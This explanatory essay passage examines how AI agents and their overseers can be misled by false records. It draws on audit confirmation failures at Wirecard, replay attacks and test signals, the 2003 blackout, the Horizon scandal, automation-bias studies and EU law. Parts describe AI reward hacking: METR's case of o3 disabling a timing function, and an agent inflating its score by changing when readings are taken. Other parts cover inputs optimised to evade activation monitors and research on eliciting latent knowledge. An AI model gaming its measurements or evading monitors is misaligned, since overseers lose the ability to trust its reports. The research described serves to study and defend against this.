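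A "blank" request asks for the balance without stating the expected figure. Fewer people reply to it because answering takes more work, but it may give more reliable evidence, since an outsider who sees a figure can simply agree with it. The vaccine agent should therefore ask a nurse "How many doses do you have?" and not "Do you still have forty?"

The international rules are similar. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505* (2018), the Irish edition of the international standard on confirmation, warns that every reply carries some risk of interception, alteration or fraud. It suggests telephoning the sender of an emailed reply to ask whether they sent it. A spoken answer alone does not count as a confirmation under either standard, so the $15 phone call would need a written follow-up. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board that sets the international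 rules is taking comments on a new standard for audit evidence until 15 December 2026 and planned to review a draft on confirmation the same month.

### Wirecard: a confirmation that came from the company

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard filed for insolvency after revealing that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. EY had audited the company for a decade. Between 2016 and 2018, EY did not check directly with Singapore's OCBC Bank, where Wirecard supposedly had up to €1 billion, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. It relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee, the firm supposed to be holding the money. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, reported that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account at the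 bank.

Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, told a Munich court that he had made fake bank statements and balance confirmations in the name of the trustee, Citadelle. Citadelle then received these documents and sent them to EY, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). By his account, EY got its evidence from a firm that looked independent, as the rules require, but a Wirecard manager had written it. Bellenhaus is himself a defendant, and the court has yet to rule. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January as the date for the verdict on the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants.

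One of EY's auditors testified that relying on the trustees complied with auditing rules at the time (Accounting Today, *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*). EY has also said that even the most robust procedures might not uncover such a fraud. This defence has some merit, because when EY did get statements from the trustees' banks, those were false too, and only interviews with the banks' top managers exposed them.

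The defence is much weaker for the earlier years, when a direct question to OCBC would probably have been enough. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* describes an investigator's finding that inconsistencies in the 2018 confirmations could also have alarmed the auditors. The Independent reports that Germany's audit regulator later fined EY's German arm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new clients "of public interest".

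Confirmation can also fail because the request goes to the wrong address. When the Italian food company Parmalat claimed to have billions that did not exist, its auditors sent a confirmation request to an address the company had supplied, which belonged to one of its lawyers. Brian Fox told Kahn that he had never checked an address when he worked as an auditor and that nobody had told him to.

Fox later founded a network through which auditors can reach the authorised person at a bank. He says some corrupt executives respond by choosing obscure foreign banks outside the network. Fox had a service to promote, but any forger has a reason to prefer sources that are hard to check. If the vaccine agent can confirm every supplier's deliveries except one, it should be more careful with that supplier rather than exempt it from the check.

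Even an honest and careful reply covers only what the auditor asked. A bank that confirms a balance does not reveal a loan from another bank, and a manufacturer that confirms shipping sixty doses does not know whether the doses froze on the way.

### Secret test signals

Forgers can prepare a statement in advance. They would have found it harder to satisfy an auditor who picked an odd sum, such as €1,037,412, and asked to see it transferred from the trustee's account to another bank that afternoon. Control engineers use the same idea to test whether sensor readings are live.

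In 2009 the engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed the replay attack, in which an intruder records a plant's sensor readings on a normal day and later feeds them to the control room while damaging the plant. The Stuxnet software, discovered in 2010, hid its sabotage of Iranian uranium centrifuges in this way. Replayed readings are consistent with one another because they were once true. Mo and Sinopoli showed that in many systems the usual test of residuals, the differences between actual and predicted readings, would raise no more alarms during a replay than on any other day. They proposed adding a small random signal to the commands that control the plant. Genuine readings respond to this signal, so a lack of response indicates a replay.

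Suppose the vaccine agent can adjust a refrigerator's thermostat. Every hour it secretly picks a change w of +0.3 °C or −0.3 °C at random, and the temperature follows within the hour. A genuine reading is then

y = m + w + e,

where m is the usual temperature and e is random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. After n hours the agent estimates m by the average reading and calculates

b = (1/n) Σ w(y − m) / 0.3².

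Since w² is always 0.3², genuine readings give a b of about 1. Replayed readings contain the response to an earlier signal unrelated to the current one, so they give a b of about 0. The standard deviation of b is roughly 1/√n for genuine readings and 1.4/√n for replayed ones. If the agent raises an alarm when b is below 0.5 after 48 hours, it will miss a replay about 0.7% of the time and raise a false alarm about 0.03% of the time.

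A weaker signal disturbs the refrigerator less but takes longer to expose a replay. With changes of 0.1 °C, the agent would need ten days to reach the same chance of missing one. Mo and Sinopoli's method generally involves this trade-off between detecting a replay sooner and keeping the plant running well. A change of 0.3 °C is harmless at 5 °C but could push the vaccine over the limit at 7.8 °C.

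The test misses some kinds of tampering. Someone who subtracts 2 °C from each live reading will pass, because the altered readings still rise and fall with the signal. An intruder who can read the thermostat commands and calculate how the refrigerator should respond can also fake readings that pass. A thermometer that has drifted will pass too, so the test cannot replace calibration.

Checking a record by sending a signal and looking for a response also requires something that the agent can influence. An agent can't find out whether a building is a school by sending it a signal. A weaker version of the check sometimes works through people. For example, the agent could send a nurse a random four-digit number and ask for a photograph of the vials in the refrigerator with the number written on a card beside them. A photograph taken last month would not contain the number. But image-editing software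 can add a number to an old picture in seconds, so the photograph would show that somebody had answered the request, not that anyone had opened the refrigerator.

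## The overseer who reads the same records as the agent

Sending a nurse to the refrigerator takes time, so an organisation may instead ask a person or a second AI model to approve what the agent proposes. Suppose the vaccine agent proposes to cancel Clinic 7's order. The manager opens the stock database, sees forty doses listed and approves the cancellation. The agent had read the same entry, so if the doses expired last month and the database still lists them as usable, the manager is no more likely to find out than the agent was.

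### What an approval adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of an agent's proposed actions rest on a false record. A reviewer who reads the same records catches 10% of these, because a few false entries look odd (a count of −3 doses, for example). That leaves 4.5% of proposed actions resting on a false record that the reviewer missed. A reviewer who can check independently, such as by phoning someone who can look in the refrigerator, catches 80% and leaves 1%.

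Adding more reviewers who read the same record hardly helps. Suppose 12.5% of the false entries contain a visible clue and each reviewer notices a clue 80% of the time, which gives the tenth above. If k reviewers look separately, the share of false entries that at least one of them catches is

0.125 × (1 − 0.2ᵏ),

which stays below 12.5% however many reviewers there are. A manager who assumed that each of ten reviewers had an independent 10% chance of catching any false entry would expect them to leave 5% × 0.9¹⁰, or 1.7%. They would actually leave 4.4%.

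| Review | False records caught | Actions that still rest on a false record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| One reviewer, same record | 10% | 4.5% |
| Ten reviewers, same record | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| One reviewer, independent channel | 80% | 1% |

If reviewers never reject a sound action, approval by a reviewer who read the same record as the agent raises the chance that the record is true from 95% to 95.5%. Approval by the reviewer with the independent channel raises it to 99%, but the two approvals look identical in the agent's log.

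The rejection rate does not show how good a reviewer is. The reviewer who reads the same record as the agent rejects 0.5% of proposals, but so would a perfect reviewer if only 0.5% of the records were false. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to check a random sample of the approved actions against the world.

A second language model can also make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model can still catch mistakes in the agent's reasoning, such as an order with an extra zero, because the text it reads contains the evidence.

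### The 2003 blackout: alarms that stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy relied on software to sound an alarm when a line failed or a reading left its limits. Shortly after 14:14, that software stalled. Nothing alerted the operators to the failure, so they assumed the grid was fine. Other parts of the system kept collecting mostly valid readings, but the operators did not know they now had to search through those readings by hand.

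At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP called about a high-voltage line that had switched off and on again five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for this event and dismissed the information. A nuclear plant, FirstEnergy's own staff and the regional coordinators also called. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees, although none was carrying more than its rated load. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the grid reliability body NERC, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect they had lost their alarms. The blackout began a few minutes after 16:00.

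FirstEnergy's computer staff had known for most of that time that something was wrong, because the failing machines had paged them. They restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running. The alarm program was still frozen, but the staff believed the repair had worked and did not check with the control room.

These operators did have an independent channel, since callers were telling them what other instruments showed. The Task Force found that they used their own outdated information to discount those reports. An independent channel doesn't help an overseer who treats every disagreement as the caller's mistake, so the 80% catch rate in the earlier example assumes that the reviewer will believe the nurse over the database.

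The operators also treated the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. Suppose the chance of trouble on some afternoon is 10%, and working alarms miss 1% of troubles and never sound falsely. Silence then lowers the chance of trouble to 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that the alarms are dead, silence lowers it only to 0.7%, and if they are certainly dead, it stays at 10%. The vaccine agent's manager has the same problem if the agent sends messages only when something is wrong. A daily test alert would help, because a missing alert would reveal the fault.

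### Horizon: accounts that courts presumed correct

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of these branches, counted their cash and compared it with the amount Horizon calculated they should have. When the cash fell short, the Post Office often demanded the difference or prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. Faults in Horizon had caused many of these shortfalls.

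The independent Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that Horizon had faults, but instead "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" while they took subpostmasters to court (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Some senior people knew that the original version, used until 2010, could make errors, according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. About 1,000 people faced prosecution, and only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted (City AM, *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*).

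Each case had several overseers. An auditor visited the branch, an investigator interviewed the subpostmaster, a lawyer decided whether to prosecute, and a court heard the case. But they generally started from the same Horizon figure, so their agreement added little evidence that the figure was right. English courts also presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence, and the defendants often could not get it. In 2019, a High Court judge examined the system's faults in detail and ruled that the original version had not been remotely robust.

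The subpostmasters were an independent channel, since they knew what had happened at their counters. A single denial is weak evidence, because a thief would also deny the theft. Hundreds of similar denials from people connected only by the software are much stronger evidence of a common fault, but only if somebody compares the cases. An agent that assesses insurance claims may know a roof only from a database entry, but it will also get complaints from people who have seen the roof. If the overseer answers each complaint by rereading that entry, the appeal won't correct the agent's errors either.

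The first volume covers the scandal's human impact and compensation. In July 2026, the Inquiry's website still listed it as the only published part of the final report, so the official account of how so many institutions came to trust Horizon was not yet complete.

### Reviewers under time pressure

Reviewers can also miss errors they have the means to find. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually recommended an answer, and the cadets could change their own. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

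Members of the public switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of the easier trials with an AI adviser. Across all trials with advice, they changed their answers 23% of the time, compared with 14% for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that their training may be the reason. Another possibility is that the cadets changed their answers less often because they were better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds. The public identified only 52%, about the rate expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

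The measure of automation bias left out the harder trials, in which the researchers had hidden one of the three identifying features. Participants could not verify the advice in those trials, so they could not fairly be blamed for following it. An overseer who has only the agent's own record can never verify what the agent reports.

Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but it also led them to abandon correct assessments for wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. A time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The study had few participants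 and only one task, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work.

Researchers measure this reliance as a weight of advice,

w = (F − I)/(A − I),

where I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. Suppose the manager thinks a clinic needs 40 doses, the agent proposes 60, and the manager settles on 50. The weight is 0.5, so half of any error in the agent's figure gets through. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own initial estimates did, and more so under time pressure. Averaging two estimates is sensible when their errors are independent. If the manager took the 40 from the database that misled the agent, it is not.

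*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people who saw an AI's recommendations needed less evidence to make a positive judgement, while people who worked without recommendations stayed cautious. Experts were better at telling cases apart, but their thresholds shifted just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. An approval screen that takes one click to approve but requires a written explanation to reject would probably have the same effect.

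### When the agent can affect the evidence about its own work

In the cases so far, a false record has misled both the agent and the overseer. Oversight is harder when the agent's own actions shape the records used to judge it. Suppose head office rates the vaccine agent by the share of temperature readings within range. The agent could raise this share by getting refrigerators repaired, or by asking nurses to take readings early in the morning, when the clinics are coolest. Training the agent on this score would favour whichever method raises it more easily, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

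Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, even though the people watching cannot tell. The researchers asked how to train a "reporter", a program that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

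People can train the reporter only on cases in which they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that gives the AI's actual belief and one that predicts what a person would conclude from the camera both answer correctly. The two give different answers only when the camera misleads people, so the training data do not favour the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour it and found a possible counterexample to each. Penalising complicated reporters, for example, could fail because translating the AI's beliefs might be more complicated than predicting a person's answer. The centre awarded $274,000 in prizes for proposals in early 2022, but none of them solved the problem.

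*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests part of this question. Each example has several measurements that are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. All the measurements can be positive either because the outcome occurred or because something tampered with them. A detector has to tell these two cases apart using a model that predicts the measurements well. It can learn from easier examples known to be free of tampering. One approach looks inside the model for signs that it predicts positive measurements for an unusual reason. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but still made many mistakes.

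Later experiments gave some grounds for optimism. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers called probes could often still recover the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best probe closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. However, these models had learned an artificial habit, and their training did not reward hiding anything from a probe. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues optimised inputs to evade monitors that read internal activity. In one test, this cut the share of harmful cases that a monitor caught from 100% to zero.

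AI agents have already tampered with measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It had asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled a function the software needed to measure the time correctly. METR could see this in the code o3 wrote. A vaccine agent that changed the hour of the readings would leave a less obvious trace.

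Even a perfect probe reveals only what the model has represented. It could show that an agent has represented the reason its readings look so good. It would not have helped with an out-of-date label that the model treated as true, because the model had no representation of the building's real use. The probe would have correctly shown the overseer that the model accepted the label, but not that the label was wrong.

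### How US Central Command changed its target reviews

After the strike on the school in Minab, Central Command (CENTCOM) worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to Maven, the targeting software. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also uses more publicly available (open-source) intelligence and has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

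Whether this is an independent channel depends on what Maven reads. If the software compares a database label with a target file that someone copied from that label, the two will match even if the label is wrong. Comparing the label with this month's satellite image can expose an error, because the image records light from the building itself. Public maps fall somewhere in between. The Decoder mentions automated comparison with services such as Google Maps, which might have flagged the school. But a map can be years old, and an enemy who knows about the check can mark a barracks as a school. Signs of civilian use on a map should therefore send the case to an analyst rather than settle it automatically. The absence of such signs does not prove that a building is military.

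Even with new images, the check is not fully independent, because the same system helps to propose targets and to check them. An error in how it interprets images or matches locations could affect both steps. The check would be more independent if a separate team labeled the building from recent images without first seeing the proposed label. It is unclear from the published accounts whether CENTCOM does this.

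According to The Yeshiva World, Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who discovers that a "barracks" is a clinic may stop one strike, but the next user will still see the old label unless somebody else changes it. An analyst's note about the Minab school went unused for a similar reason.

The pace of the war limits what people can add. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Former officials told him that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. But if comparing a target with recent images takes an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. For buildings that planners had listed long before the war, analysts could have finished this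 work in advance. Targets that appear during the fighting are harder to check, and forces may have to choose between striking fewer of them and accepting more mistakes.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general oversight duties. They apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify situations that may present a risk and monitor the system in use, among other purposes (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively and that its designers help them stay aware of automation bias (DATUREX's *Human oversight*). Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight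 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024).

None of these duties requires anyone to compare a record with the thing it describes. If a log showed that the agent read "40 doses" and that a trained manager approved cancelling the order, it could satisfy all three duties even though the refrigerator was empty. The log would still be valuable after an accident, because investigators could see which entry had misled the agent.

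Other provisions come closer. Article 26 also requires organisations that control a system's input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose. This covers unrepresentative records but does not mention stale or forged ones. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and to resist attempts to manipulate them. A regulator could read that as a reason to verify important inputs, though the article does not require this. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but both may be looking at the same poor photograph.

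These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

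In the amending law, the European Union attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. A system already on the market before the date the rules apply to it generally stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. The standards could still turn the general wording of Article 15 into specific checks of input data. The Act does not cover military systems such as Maven, and an agent that only orders vaccine stock would probably not count as high-risk.

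The United States has begun work on standards for AI agents, but the results are voluntary. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked for comments on securing AI agents against threats such as hidden instructions in the data they read. The next month it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and another part of NIST published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they can access. These efforts could make it clearer which agent acted and on whose authority, but they do not require anyone to check whether the agent's records were true.

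Older professions have stricter rules. As described earlier, AS 2310 requires auditors to get evidence about the money itself, and Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires military planners to get evidence about the building itself, so signing the existing entry does not satisfy either rule.
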